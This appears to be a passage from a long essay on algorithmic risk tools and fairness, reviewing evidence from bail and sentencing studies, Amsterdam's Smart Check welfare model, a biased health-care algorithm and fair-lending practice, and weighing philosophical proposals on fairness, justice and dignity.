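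The judges did badly because they were inconsistent about risk. They released defendants with a predicted risk of 75% almost as often as those with a risk of 48%. They were too lenient with high-risk people facing minor charges and too harsh with low-risk people facing serious ones. Stricter judges jailed extra people from across the whole range of risk, rather than just the next-riskiest defendants. Even a model that imitated the judges did better than them, presumably because it copied their general habits without their lapses.

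Such a study is difficult mainly because nobody knows what jailed defendants would have done if released. Suppose 100 defendants look identical on paper, and a judge releases 60 and jails 40 because of something she noticed in court. Of the 60 she releases, 12 (20%) misbehave. An algorithm that uses only the paperwork will rate all 100 at 20% and predict that 20 of them would misbehave if everyone were released. But if the judge was right to worry, and half of the 40 would have misbehaved, the total would be 32.

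To estimate how jailed defendants would have behaved if released, Kleinberg and his co-authors compared lenient and strict judges, who saw similar defendants because the court assigned cases at random. Suppose a strict judge releases 60 of 100 defendants and 12 misbehave, while a more lenient judge releases 80 of a similar 100 and 22 misbehave. The extra 20 releases account for ten of those 22, so the risk in that group is about 50%. For the 20 defendants whom even the lenient judge jails, the researchers had to try different assumptions. Their estimates also compare actual judges with a machine whose recommendations are always followed.

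Other comparisons have been less favorable to machines. The Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which dozens of American jurisdictions use, rates defendants by their age and eight facts about their criminal history. In one study that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi discuss, following its recommendations would have led to more mistakes and more needless cash bail than the judges' own decisions did. In laboratory experiments, ordinary people sometimes predict reoffending as well as an algorithm does. They do considerably worse when nobody tells them after each guess whether it was right, which is closer to a judge's situation.

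### Kentucky's recommendations

In practice, judges usually see a score and then decide for themselves. In 2011, Kentucky's courts scored defendants with twelve yes/no questions, which *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) reproduces. A pending case added seven points, and a prior felony conviction added one. Judges learned only whether the total made a defendant a low, moderate or high risk. That June, a new law recommended that they set no money bail for low- or moderate-risk defendants. About 90% of cases fell into those two groups, but judges had been waiving money bail in only 32% of them.

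Albright (2024), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, uses this change to separate the effect of a recommendation from that of a prediction. Judges already had the predictions, so if they used the tool only for information, the recommendation should have made no difference. Yet the share of low- and moderate-risk defendants who avoided money bail rose by about 15 percentage points. Albright suggests that the recommendation made judges more willing to forgo money bail because the legislature would share the blame if someone they released committed a crime. The law also required judges to consider the risk levels, which some had ignored before, and this could explain part of the increase. In a 2025 version, Albright allows for this and still attributes most of the increase to the recommendation.

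White defendants' chance of avoiding money bail rose by 17.5 percentage points, and Black defendants' by 9.4. Albright's figures support Narayanan's point about Kentucky, because about three-quarters of this difference disappears after allowing for differences between judges. That makes personal prejudice a less likely explanation, but a strict judge still disadvantages a Black defendant who can't afford bail, even if the judge is equally strict with everyone.

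If every judge had followed the tool's recommendation, Black defendants would have been 3.3 percentage points less likely than white defendants to avoid money bail, because their risk scores were higher on average. The actual gap was 9.3 percentage points. By this measure, the tool on its own would have produced more equal outcomes than the judges who used it did.

The effect on releases from jail was small. According to the American Constitution Society (2018), the release rate for low- and moderate-risk defendants rose from 63% to 67%, while full compliance would have raised it by 37 points. Some defendants who avoided money bail would presumably have paid it and been released anyway.

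### Mercy and mistakes in Virginia

Virginia introduced a risk score for sentencing in the early 2000s, mainly to keep low-risk, nonviolent offenders out of jail and prison. Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, compared nonviolent offenders on either side of the cutoff. Those who narrowly qualified for an alternative punishment were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. But offenders with higher scores got longer sentences, so overall incarceration did not change. They also found no robust evidence that reoffending fell. In the version published in 2024, they again report no detectable gain in public safety or reduction in incarceration.

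The judges' treatment of young people is part of the explanation. Youth is one of the strongest predictors of reoffending, so young offenders got high scores. Judges often showed them leniency anyway, following a long tradition of regarding the young as less to blame. The tool still raised young offenders' chance of incarceration by 4 percentage points relative to older offenders, but the increase would have been 15 points if judges had always followed the tool. This leniency counts as error if judges are graded only on prediction, but many people would consider it just. It is a good reason not to assume that better predictions make for better decisions.

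However, judges were also more likely to use their discretion to be lenient with high-scoring white defendants than with Black defendants who had the same scores, which is much harder to defend. Stevenson and Doleac found no effect of the tool on racial disparities statewide, but disparities grew in the courts it influenced most.

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) found that 90% of the bail judges it studied did worse than an algorithm when they overruled it. The judges who did better seem to have picked out useful information that the algorithm lacked. For example, they were stricter with defendants accused of violence against an adult, while the other judges tended to jail people with an out-of-state address, which predicts little. The sample had only 62 judges, so only about six may have done better.

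Court staff also override risk scores. Riley (2024), in *Overriding (In)justice*, studied pretrial officers at work and traced their overrides to personal, professional and organizational causes. Riley doubts that risk tools can guarantee racial or economic equity in the long run.

### Randomized trials

A meta-analysis of 22 observational studies found that risk tools reduce incarceration, with an odds ratio of 0.63, which would lower a rate of 50% to about 39%. But more than half of those studies had a serious risk of bias. For example, a court that adopts a tool may be pursuing other reforms at the same time. Trials avoid this problem by randomly choosing which cases come with a score.

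The first such trial of judges covered 1,891 cases, and judges saw a risk score, the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), in some of them. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), based on preliminary data, found that the score had little overall effect on decisions. It seemed to make judges more lenient with women and stricter with men it rated as risky, but it had no substantial effect on racial differences. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) found that the recommendations did not make judges' decisions about cash bail more accurate. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, judges followed the recommendations 70% of the time, and error rates did not change significantly for either sex or across races.

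In *Triage Score*, Imai, Shin and colleagues (2026) report on a larger trial of the PSA in Utah, with 9,855 cases. When the tool favored release without cash bail, judges who saw the recommendation agreed about 28% of the time, compared with about 20% for judges who didn't see it. Over all cases, seeing the PSA raised the share of defendants released without cash bail from about 18% to 24%.

Whether that is an improvement depends on how one weighs the harms. Suppose five more defendants in every hundred avoid cash bail, and one of them commits a crime that bail would have prevented. The change is worthwhile only if that crime is less than five times as bad as imposing cash bail on one person. Imai and colleagues repeated their analysis with many weights. The more harm they assumed cash bail does, the more often the judges with scores did better, but for some weights the data were inconclusive.

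They also point out that a risk score doesn't measure whether intervening would help. Two defendants might each have a 40% risk of rearrest if released without bail. If cash bail would lower the first one's risk to 10% and leave the second one's unchanged, the case for imposing it on the first is much stronger. Jailing the second would burden him and bring no benefit, except perhaps while he is locked up. Imai and colleagues propose "triage scores" that account for what would happen under each decision, though they have not built one for courts to use.

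Judges often overrule these tools, and in Virginia they seemed to rely on the score less over time. The trials and the Virginia study therefore give little support to the fear that judges will sign whatever the computer recommends. This may not hold for a benefit official with 400 files a day, who has less independence and time than a judge.

Most of the tools in these studies are also very simple. The PSA assigns points to nine factors, and most other risk tools in courts use similarly old statistical methods. Unlike a language model, they can't read a police report or ask a defendant a follow-up question. The results therefore don't show whether language models would judge people better or worse than human assessors, or how judges would respond to a language model's advice.

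### Being judged by a computer

Counts of jailings and rearrests do not show how people experience the decisions made about them. In an early study of this experience, *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'*, Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues (2018) interviewed 19 people in a British city about invented cases in which a computer decided against someone, for instance by refusing a loan or a promotion, or freezing a bank account.

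Many participants found the decisions impersonal or degrading. The phrase in the title comes from one who objected that the computer had ignored a man's actual ability. Another complained that there was "no sense of negotiation". But some were content with a refusal if the person could have acted differently. One approved of a loan refusal because the explanation told the applicant that an extra £2,000 of income would have been enough. Another thought it made little sense to judge a computer morally, since it just does what people tell it to. People may therefore find a refusal from a machine colder than one from a person, but less personally insulting.

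Binns and colleagues then tested explanations online. They showed 325 people a series of cases with one kind of explanation or none, and the kind of explanation generally made little difference to how just the decisions seemed. Another 65 people, who saw several kinds for the same case, did have preferences. They tended to give low ratings to explanations that cited a similar customer, such as that Sarah can't have the cheapest car insurance because Claire, who drives much as she does, had an accident. They preferred to hear what would have changed the result.

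The study cannot show that people find machines less fair than humans, because nobody in it rated a human's decision. A human bank clerk who refused a loan with a curt reference to Claire might have been rated just as badly. Every case ended in a refusal, and none affected the participants. The researchers dropped questions such as whether people could express their views, partly because participants found them hard to apply to a computer. The ratings therefore cover information, process and outcomes, but not whether the person was treated with respect. The study's findings about dignity come from the 19 interviews.

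Whom researchers ask also matters. For *Co-Designing Organizational Justice Indicators for Algorithmic Systems* (2026), Robledo Yamamoto, Mattei and colleagues held workshops with nine employees of Kiva, a nonprofit that lets people lend small sums to borrowers around the world. The employees were concerned about who gets funded through Kiva's loan recommendations, and also about how the system reaches its results and how it treats people. But they were speaking for borrowers, who may have different concerns.

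### If the machine listened

Several complaints in the interviews were about the lack of things a machine could provide. One participant thought the computer might find that people were "fine" if it asked them more questions. If a program asked why someone had missed a payment, considered the answer and sometimes changed its decision, it would meet this complaint and partly meet the one about negotiation.

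Other complaints would probably remain after a hearing. Some participants objected to predicting what a person will do from what other people did, and a hearing could remove that objection only if the person's answers could outweigh the statistics. The objection also applies to a human official who relies on the same statistics. The complaint that the decision is impersonal is the most likely to remain even after a good hearing, because it may be about whether a person or a machine is listening.

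People also sometimes decide without a hearing. The judges in the Utah trial made their first decision about bail from written files, through an online system, before the defendant or a lawyer could say anything. If defendants dislike automated bail decisions, part of the reason may be that they get no hearing, but these judges didn't give them one before the first decision either.

An experiment could separate these explanations by varying who decides and whether there is a hearing with reasons, and keeping everything else the same. Suppose people rate their treatment from 0 to 10. Without a hearing, human officials score 4 and the machine scores 3. With a hearing, the officials score 7. If the machine also scores 7, its low score was due to the missing hearing. If it scores 6, the gap remains, and people seem to want a human for some further reason. Participants would have to know that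 the officials and the machine are equally accurate. Otherwise, they might rate the machine lower because they expect it to make more mistakes.

### Whether feeling degraded is evidence

Whether people feel degraded doesn't always match whether they have been wronged. A claimant who is furious that a computer rejected her may wrongly believe that it never processed her documents. Another may be happy with a friendly official who has secretly decided against her because of her accent. A survey would count only the first case as a violation of dignity.

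Feelings are better evidence when the people who report them know how the decision was made and still object after any misunderstandings have been cleared up. They are also better evidence when they come from the people who were judged, since someone reading about a stranger's loan has little at stake. Researchers should ask people whom the decision favored as well as those it went against, because if only the losers feel degraded, they may mostly be upset about losing.

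How much survey evidence matters depends on why an automated decision is supposed to be disrespectful. If the reason is that people generally understand it as an insult, surveys are close to direct evidence. But if the reason is that a person must bear the moral weight of a grave decision, as Susienka argues, surveys show at most how many people share her view. Many philosophical arguments start from such intuitions, so near-universal agreement after careful thought would be some evidence for her view, but a majority could still be mistaken.

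The most useful comparison would involve real decisions with modest stakes, such as appeals against parking fines. A city could randomly assign appeals to human officials or a program, hold every hearing in writing and in the same format, and ask people to rate their treatment before and after learning who had decided. If ratings of the program were lower from the start, something in the hearing was worse, and the city could try to fix it. If they fell only after people learned that no human had been involved, the city could ask why. Some would probably say they no longer trusted the result, and evidence of the program's accuracy might reassure them. If others accepted that the result was right but still felt slighted, that would be the clearest evidence that people want a human decision for its own sake.

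## Whether meeting a fairness measure makes decisions more just

People who favor calibrated scores or equal error rates usually expect a tool that passes their test to treat people better. Narayanan, who thinks injustice lies mostly in institutions, expects passing such a test to help much less. Both views are partly predictions about what happens when a city or a bank adopts a fairness measure, so evidence can support or weaken them.

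### Amsterdam's Smart Check

In 2019 Amsterdam began designing Smart Check, a model to pick out welfare applications likely to contain serious errors. Until then, caseworkers had read each application and sent suspicious ones to investigators, who can demand bank statements and visit applicants at home unannounced. More than half of these investigations found nothing wrong. The city hoped to investigate fewer people and find errors in a greater share of cases.

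Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the newspaper Trouw investigated the project together. Their main article, the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), reports that the city predicted the model would keep up to 125 people out of debt collection and save €2.4 million a year. Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025) stresses the aim of keeping people out of debt collection. People who receive too much assistance have to repay the excess, so an early check can protect the person who made the mistake.

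After the childcare benefits scandal, the city took unusual care with Smart Check. It chose an "explainable boosting machine", a model that shows how much each detail adds to a score. The model used 15 details, such as an applicant's assets and the number of addresses on file. It left out sex, nationality and age, as well as postal codes, which can reveal ethnicity. The city's entry in the Dutch Algorithm Register, *Researchworthiness*, describes a human review in which one employee would check each flag, another would investigate, and a third would decide on the application. The city also measured the bias of its own caseworkers, which governments rarely do before they bring in a model.

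The city chose the "false positive share" as its fairness measure. This is the share of everyone in a group whom the model wrongly flags, the same quantity Hinsch considered. The city wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly, and it thought equal predictive values had more to do with efficiency. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives these figures for the first version of the model.

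| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| False positive share | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| False positive rate | 25.9% | 43.9% |

Dutch applicants do worse in the second row and non-Dutch applicants in the other three. The last two rows imply that 47% of the Dutch applicants in this dataset and 60% of the non-Dutch applicants needed investigation. With those base rates, the city's measure allows a sizable inequality. If the false positive share were 10% in both groups, a Dutch applicant who did not need investigation would have a 19% chance of being flagged, and a non-Dutch one a 25% chance. The measure does have a practical advantage, since the city could calculate it by checking only the people it flagged.

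### The correction and the pilot

The city first ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts re-examined the flagged applications, with no consequences for the applicants. The model wrongly flagged non-Dutch applicants 30% more often than Dutch ones, and people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as people with a Western one.

To correct this, the programmers changed how much each past case counted in training. Suppose that 60 of 100 non-Western applicants in the old files needed investigation, compared with 45 of 100 Western applicants. A programmer can count each of the 60 as 0.875 of a case and each of the other 40 as about 1.19 cases, then adjust the Western files the opposite way, until 52.5% of each group appears to have needed investigation. The algorithm is then less likely to treat details common among non-Western applicants as signs of error.

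The correction removed nearly all of the gap between Western and non-Western applicants. But the share of flags that were wrong came to differ more between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants, and the disadvantage of full-time parents grew. Lighthouse Reports describes the conflict between fairness measures as mathematically guaranteed. That is slightly too strong, because a model with better information can narrow several gaps at once, although reweighting old files adds no information.

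In the city's tests, the corrected model was also 20% more accurate than caseworkers. In the spring and summer of 2023, the city tried it on nearly 1,600 real applications. The table shows which group each procedure wrongly flagged more often.

| | By nationality | By sex |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers | Dutch | Women |
| First model, in tests | Non-Dutch, by 30% | Men, by 14% |
| Corrected model, in tests | About equal | Men |
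| Corrected model, in the pilot | Dutch | Women, by 22% |

The journalists found that the pilot led to more investigations, not fewer, and that the model was hardly better than caseworkers at finding applications with errors. But the city's research platform, Openresearch.amsterdam, reports that the model appeared to do better than the old method, with fewer false positives, and that the analysis of bias was inconclusive.

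The two accounts of the model's effectiveness are hard to reconcile. The city's verdict on bias could be right, because the pilot was small. Suppose it covered 800 men and 800 women, and the model wrongly flagged 80 of the men and 98 of the women. The women's rate would be about 22% higher, but chance alone would produce a gap that large roughly 15% of the time. If the model wrongly flagged 240 men and 293 women, the women's rate would still be about 22% higher, but chance would be a very unlikely explanation.

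Lighthouse Reports suggests that the threshold was too low. More than half of the cases in the training files had needed investigation, while caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people. A higher threshold would have fixed that, but it's less clear why the bias changed direction. In Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won't fix algorithmic discrimination*, the researcher Hilde Weerts draws the general lesson that one can only really establish discrimination after it has happened.

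### Why the city stopped

The people Smart Check would be used to assess had opposed it from early on. In late 2021 the city presented the plan to its Participation Council, a group of up to 15 benefit recipients and representatives of interest groups. Its members objected to using age as a sign of fraud and to the lack of democratic control. They also thought it disproportionate to process so much personal data when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. The council wanted the city to end the project, but the city kept it and dropped only age and some other details.

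Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, warned that equal results for migrants overall could hide unfairness to migrant women, or to migrant women in certain neighborhoods. Hu makes a similar point about Emily, who belongs to many groups at once. In November 2023, de Zwart advised the city to stop, partly because the city had not shown that the model was useful enough to justify the risk.

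Later that month Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, ended the pilot because the city could not be certain the model did not discriminate. The project's manager had wanted to test it for about another year. The city had spent roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 on Deloitte consultants. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on the model, told the journalists that stopping was "a bit like no decision". The work went back to caseworkers, although the city's analysis had found them biased against women and Dutch nationals.

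Smart Check passed its fairness test on one set of applicants and apparently failed it on the next, so an institution that relies on such a test has to repeat it on live cases. The Amsterdam case doesn't show whether meeting the measure would have made welfare checks more just, because the live model probably never met it.

The Participation Council's objections are better evidence for Narayanan's side, because most of them would apply even to a model with no gap. According to the Pulitzer Center, Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member, had always considered the existing process discriminatory too. She and other advocates cared more about constant paperwork, the city's distrust and benefits that lagged behind the cost of living. De Zwart asked why the city didn't build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to benefits but had not applied.

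### Predicting cost when the aim is care

A tool can also predict accurately for every group and still be unjust if it predicts the wrong thing. A well-known example is an American algorithm for choosing patients who need extra care, such as help from dedicated nurses. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) found that the algorithm predicted the cost of a patient's care as a substitute for how ill the patient was. The health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so the algorithm gave Black patients scores that were too low for their needs.

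Obermeyer and colleagues studied the scores and health records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at one large hospital. Patients above the 97th percentile automatically qualified for the program. At that score, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and white patients had 3.8. Correcting the disparity would have raised the share of Black patients among those who received extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

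Suppose a hospital will spend $6,000 on a Black patient and $8,000 on an equally ill white patient. An algorithm that predicts both sums perfectly satisfies calibration and equalized odds when cost is the target, but it still ranks the white patient above the Black patient.

The case is a reason not to trust a fairness measure whose target nobody has examined. But the researchers also found the injustice by using a fairness measure, checking whether the scores were calibrated for illness. They could do this because the hospital had good records of illness. Auditors often lack good records of the outcome that matters. Courts record arrests rather than crimes, and Amsterdam admitted that deciding which old cases had been "investigation worthy" was partly subjective.

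The problem can be harder to see with loans, because repayment seems to be exactly what the bank wants to predict. In a 2020 comment in *Nature*, Kusner and Loftus point out that a disabled person may be unable to repay because employers discriminated against her. Equality of opportunity would not help her in that case.

Obermeyer's team then worked with the algorithm's maker. Black patients had been sicker than white patients with the same score, and a test version that predicted a mixture of health and cost reduced this gap by 84%. In 2024 the US health department adopted a rule requiring health providers to look for decision tools that use details such as race, sex or age, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from using them.

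Removing race from a medical algorithm can also make its predictions less accurate for Black patients. In *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities* (2024), a cancer risk score that left out race underestimated Black participants' risk, partly because their family history records were less complete. Adjusting for race improved the score's calibration, and Black participants then made up 74.4% of the half with the highest predicted risk, up from 66.1%. This is some of the best evidence that calibration can help a disadvantaged group, provided the algorithm predicts the right outcome. It shows who would get priority for screening, but not whether anyone's health improved.

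### When more loans do harm

In *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* (2018), the computer scientist Lydia Liu and her colleagues study how a fairness measure affects people after the decision. In their model, a borrower's credit score rises if she repays and falls by more if she defaults. If repaying adds 75 points and defaulting subtracts 150, for example, a loan raises her expected score only when her chance of repaying is above two-thirds. A bank that gains $1 on each repaid loan and loses $4 on each default lends only to people with at least an 80% chance of repaying.

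Suppose a group of 1,000 applicants includes 200 with a 90% chance of repaying, 300 with a 70% chance and 500 with a 50% chance. Without a fairness requirement, the bank lends to the first 200. Statistical parity would require it to lend to the same share of this group as of another group, starting with the safest applicants.

| Share who get a loan | Expected repayments | Expected defaults | Change in the group's average score |
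|---|---|---|---|
| 20% (the bank's choice) | 180 | 20 | +10.5 |
| 50% | 390 | 110 | +12.8 |
| 70% | 490 | 210 | +5.3 |
| 90% | 590 | 310 | −2.3 |

If the bank lends to half of the other group, statistical parity helps this group. If it lends to 70%, this group still gains, but less than it would have without the requirement. At 90%, this group's average score falls. The bank satisfies statistical parity exactly in each of the last three rows. Equality of opportunity can have the same effect. About 640 people in this group would repay, and if the bank has to lend to 92% of them, as it does in the other group, it must make the same 900 loans.

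The model leaves a lot out. A credit score is only a rough guide to how someone's life is going, since a repaid loan may have bought the car a borrower needed to get to work, and a default may have cost a borrower their home. The average also doesn't show that 590 people each gain 75 points while 310 each lose 150. Whether that trade-off is acceptable depends on the pattern of distribution one thinks just. Finally, the example assumes that the bank knows everyone's real chance of repaying. Liu and her colleagues show that if a bank underestimates a group's chances of repaying, fairness measures are more likely to help that group, because some of the extra loans go to people who were already good risks.

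The model shows that a bank can't tell from a fairness measure alone whether meeting it does harm, and would have to follow its borrowers to find out. It doesn't show that fairness measures usually do harm.

### Fifty years of fair lending

American lenders have had a legal duty not to discriminate for about fifty years and have used algorithms for most of that time. In *The Fair Lending Model*, Black, Bogen and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and outside vendors about how lenders meet this duty. Every interviewee who worked at a lender covered by the law described a dedicated fair-lending team.

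Such teams typically begin by removing inputs that reveal race or another protected characteristic. For the models that matter most to customers, they then compare results across groups, often by dividing one group's approval rate by another's. Many lenders don't hold data on race, so they estimate it from surnames and addresses. If the gap between groups is too large, the teams look for a "less discriminatory algorithm", which performs about as well with a smaller gap. Most remove one input at a time and retrain the model. A few build thousands of candidate models and choose the fairest among those within 1% or 2% of the best performance. That limit should prevent the worst result in Liu's model, because an algorithm that predicts almost as well is unlikely to add a great many defaults.

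Other lenders use a less demanding test. One checks that the gap between groups in its model's predicted default rates is no wider than the gap in their past default rates. This is close to Eva's base-rate tracking, and it uses the past gap as its baseline, whatever caused that gap.

The interviews leave little doubt that the law changes what lenders do. One lawyer said that without the legal risk "we wouldn't even do this review." Routine visits by government examiners seem to matter more than lawsuits. Employment law relies mainly on complaints from victims, but financial examiners can inspect a bank without a complaint. Some interviewees work in compliance and may overrate its importance, but their admission that firms act mainly out of fear of regulators seems more credible because it reflects badly on their employers.

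The teams have limited power, however. Executives can reject a fairer model and accept the legal risk, and many refuse to give up any accuracy. One interviewee said that modelers would object to a change of one millionth in a standard performance score. Another wondered why a firm that lets a model get 2.5% or 5% worse before retraining it won't accept a similar loss to reduce a racial gap. Many lenders also withhold data on race from the people who build the models, for fear of breaking the ban on using it, so some modelers learn only that their model failed, not why. Testing mostly covers race and sex, although the law protects other groups too.

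The pressure on lenders may now be weakening. Since the interviews, the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau has removed liability for disparate impact (unjustified gaps in results) from its main rule on credit discrimination, but courts have consistently found that the underlying law still prohibits disparate impact.

Black and colleagues give good evidence that supervision makes lenders test their models and sometimes replace them. But interviews can't show how many more people got loans as a result, or whether those people were better off a few years later. So even after fifty years, the oldest programs of this kind don't establish whether meeting a fairness measure makes lending more just.

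### Evidence that would decide the matter

A better test would follow people after the decision. A city could randomly assign welfare applications to caseworkers, to the most accurate model available, or to the same model adjusted to meet a fairness measure. Investigators would check a random sample of the applications that each procedure cleared to estimate how many errors it missed. Two years later, the city would compare the applicants' debts, rent arrears and wrongly refused benefits, group by group.

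If the adjusted model left the worse-treated group better off with little harm to everyone else, that would be strong evidence for the measure. If the adjustment made little difference, the city could test a change to the institution itself, such as requesting a missing document by letter before summoning anyone. Narayanan's side would have the stronger argument if the letter did much more good than the adjustment.

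If a model wrongly flags 10% of men and 12.2% of women, the city's trial would need about 3,200 men and 3,200 women to have an 80% chance of detecting the gap. That is four times as many applications as Amsterdam's pilot covered.

The federal rule change on lending may provide a natural experiment, because some lenders will probably stop looking for less discriminatory models while others continue. American mortgage lenders must publish data on individual loans, so researchers could compare approvals at the two kinds of lender. With repayment records, they could also see whether the extra borrowers approved by lenders that kept looking also kept their homes.

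According to the University of Amsterdam's *Risk profiling by the government* (2026), Dutch public bodies register their profiling systems so poorly that it is unclear how often or in what ways they use them.

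## Proposals for satisfying fairness, justice and dignity together

A benefit office has to choose a tool before trials can show which fairness measures improve people's lives. It also has to answer claimants who complain of unequal risks, heavy burdens and never getting a hearing. Published proposals for addressing all these complaints follow four main strategies: give fairness, justice and dignity separate roles, derive all three from respect, treat dignity as a limit on everything else, or let the public decide how to balance them.

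The office's three imaginary tools provide a test. All three find 80% of overclaimers in each group, so they differ only in which innocent people they flag. As before, a wrongful investigation lowers welfare by 2 units in the first group and 1 in the second.

| | First tool | Second tool | Third tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Innocent people flagged, first group | 100 | 50 | 55 |
| Innocent people flagged, second group | 40 | 80 | 10 |
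| Flags that are right, first group | 80% | 89% | 88% |
| Flags that are right, second group | 80% | 67% | 94% |

### Giving each value its own job

Hinsch sets four requirements for a decision procedure. Two are procedural. The decision must serve a legitimate purpose, and the procedure must treat people equally, which for him means equal predictive values. The other two concern distributive justice. The burdens on individuals must be proportionate, and the results must fit a just distribution of benefits and burdens across society. A procedure must meet both kinds of requirement, so doing well on one kind can't make up for failing the other.

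Recovering overpaid benefits is a legitimate purpose, but requiring equal treatment already favours a worse tool. The first tool's flags are equally reliable for both groups, while the reliability of the third tool's flags differs by 6 percentage points. Yet the third tool is better for innocent people in both groups and misses no more overclaimers. To make its flags equally reliable, the office would have to flag 12 more innocent people in the second group, which would help nobody. Hinsch can avoid this result because he tolerates some difference between groups, but he doesn't say how much.

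Hinsch judges proportionality by comparing the burden on a person with what an institution gains by using a particular model. For example, lenders that look only at credit history turn away young people who have had no chance to build one, and the convenience of using so few criteria may not justify that. He also thinks the average burden is the wrong measure, because a low score for moving house often does far more damage to someone with little money and education than to a well-paid professional. The office would therefore have to find out how an investigation affects the claimants with the fewest resources, and make it less burdensome for them. Hinsch thinks philosophical argument cannot determine the heaviest burden that anyone may be made to bear. He leaves that to informed common sense and, in the end, to a fair political process.

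The requirement of a just overall distribution applies to more than the office's decisions. Hinsch finds it puzzling to say that a group has been treated unfairly when none of its members has. But he thinks lasting inequalities in income or social position can be unjust even if every procedure is fair. In a competitive market without discrimination, for instance, the lowest wages might not cover necessities, and the remedy would be redistribution. Likewise, if investigations fall mostly on the first group because its members are poorer and have more complicated claims, the remedy may be simpler rules or higher benefits. This approach is sensible, but the office has no instructions if the legislature does nothing. Hinsch does not rank the four requirements for cases where no available option meets them all.

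Dignity has no clear role in this scheme. A program that stopped payments without letting anyone reply could pass all four tests if it was accurate enough and the burdens were light.

### Deriving everything from respect

In *Beyond bias and discrimination*, a paper on algorithms in health care, Giovanola and Tiribelli (2022) look for a single basis for fairness, justice and dignity. They distinguish two kinds of respect. The first is owed equally to all persons as persons, and the philosopher Ian Carter describes it as treating people as "opaque", without assessing their merits. The second is respect for someone as a particular individual, with her own commitments, relationships and projects.

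They base three principles on this respect. Fair equality of opportunity requires real chances for everyone, not just the absence of legal barriers. The difference principle gives priority to the least advantaged. The equal right to justification, an idea from the philosopher Rainer Forst, rules out relations between people that nobody can adequately justify to those involved. *Weapons of moral construction?* (2022), a companion paper on algorithmic decisions in general, replaces the difference principle with "fair equality of relationship".

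Under the right to justification, the benefit office would have to tell a claimant how the tool has profiled her, what information it used and why that led to a flag, so that she can contest the result. The office would not have to publish all its code, but if it cannot justify a tool's decisions to people who ask, policymakers should prohibit the tool. The office could also use details such as age to decide whom to offer extra help, though it should generally provide the help only if the person asks. An older claimant may or may not struggle with an online form, and it is disrespectful either to ignore her difficulty or to assume that she has one.

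This approach is also useful for cases in which claimants are partly to blame. Luck egalitarians think justice requires compensating people for bad luck but not for the results of risks they chose to take. Critics such as Elizabeth Anderson object that abandoning people who made bad choices treats them as lesser citizens, and Giovanola and Tiribelli draw on this objection to argue that fairness also concerns how people relate to one another. On this view, the office could reclaim money from someone who carelessly forgot to report a pay rise, but not in a way that ruins her. The Dutch tax authority's all-or-nothing rule on childcare benefits would clearly fail this test.

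Explaining and correcting profiles takes staff time. Offering help only on request also favors confident and well-informed claimants, as appeals do. More fundamentally, the two kinds of respect can conflict. An inspector who wants to know why a claimant moved three times may have to ask about her marriage, but respecting her as opaque is a reason not to pry. Letting her decide whether to answer is probably the best the office can do, though if she declines, it will know her less well as an individual.

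Respect also gives little help in choosing between the tools. If the first group is the least advantaged, the difference principle favors the second tool, as maximin did. Fair equality of relationship provides no figure for comparing them. The two papers ground different lists of principles in the same respect, which suggests that respect inspires the principles but does not strictly imply them.

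Other proposals that start from people's standing as equals face the same difficulty. Zhang's *Affirmative Algorithms* argues that most prominent fairness measures equalize some form of accuracy and so miss the point of equality, and it proposes relational equality instead. Engelmann and Susser's *From Fair Representation to Just Recognition in Generative AI* (2026) uses the political theorist Nancy Fraser's standard of "parity of participation", which requires that people can take part in society as equals. The paper is about how chatbots and image generators depict social groups, but Fraser's standard covers both money and status, so it suits a benefit office too. The office could ask whether people it has wrongly investigated still dare to claim what they are entitled to. A survey could answer that question, but the results would not settle how to share out the wrongful flags.

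### Dignity as a limit

A third strategy ranks the values. Ahn (2026), in *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle*, proposes a two-stage rule. An institution first excludes every use of AI that fails certain minimum conditions, which must have their own justification. It then compares the remaining options on several criteria. Good performance on one criterion can make up for a weakness on another, but not for failing a minimum condition. German constitutional law treats dignity similarly, since courts may not weigh it against other rights.

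One reason to treat dignity separately is that adjusting a tool's results cannot supply it. Changing the tool's threshold, for example, would not give anyone a hearing. The Prindle Institute (2026), an ethics center, points out that people can define a fair outcome and adjust an algorithm until it produces that outcome, but that whether the procedure treats people as free is a separate question.

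The office would have to write down its minimum conditions before looking at any tool. It might rule out secret scoring, penalties based on a flag alone, and penalties imposed without giving the claimant reasons and a chance to answer. All three tools could pass, because these conditions mostly concern what officials do with a flag. But the office would have to reject a tool that secretly read claimants' private messages, even if that tool never flagged an innocent person.

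A minimum condition is different from a goal that always comes first. If the office had to promote dignity as far as possible before considering anything else, it would spend its whole budget on longer and longer hearings. With a minimum condition, it can make every hearing adequate and then spend anything left on reducing wrongful flags.

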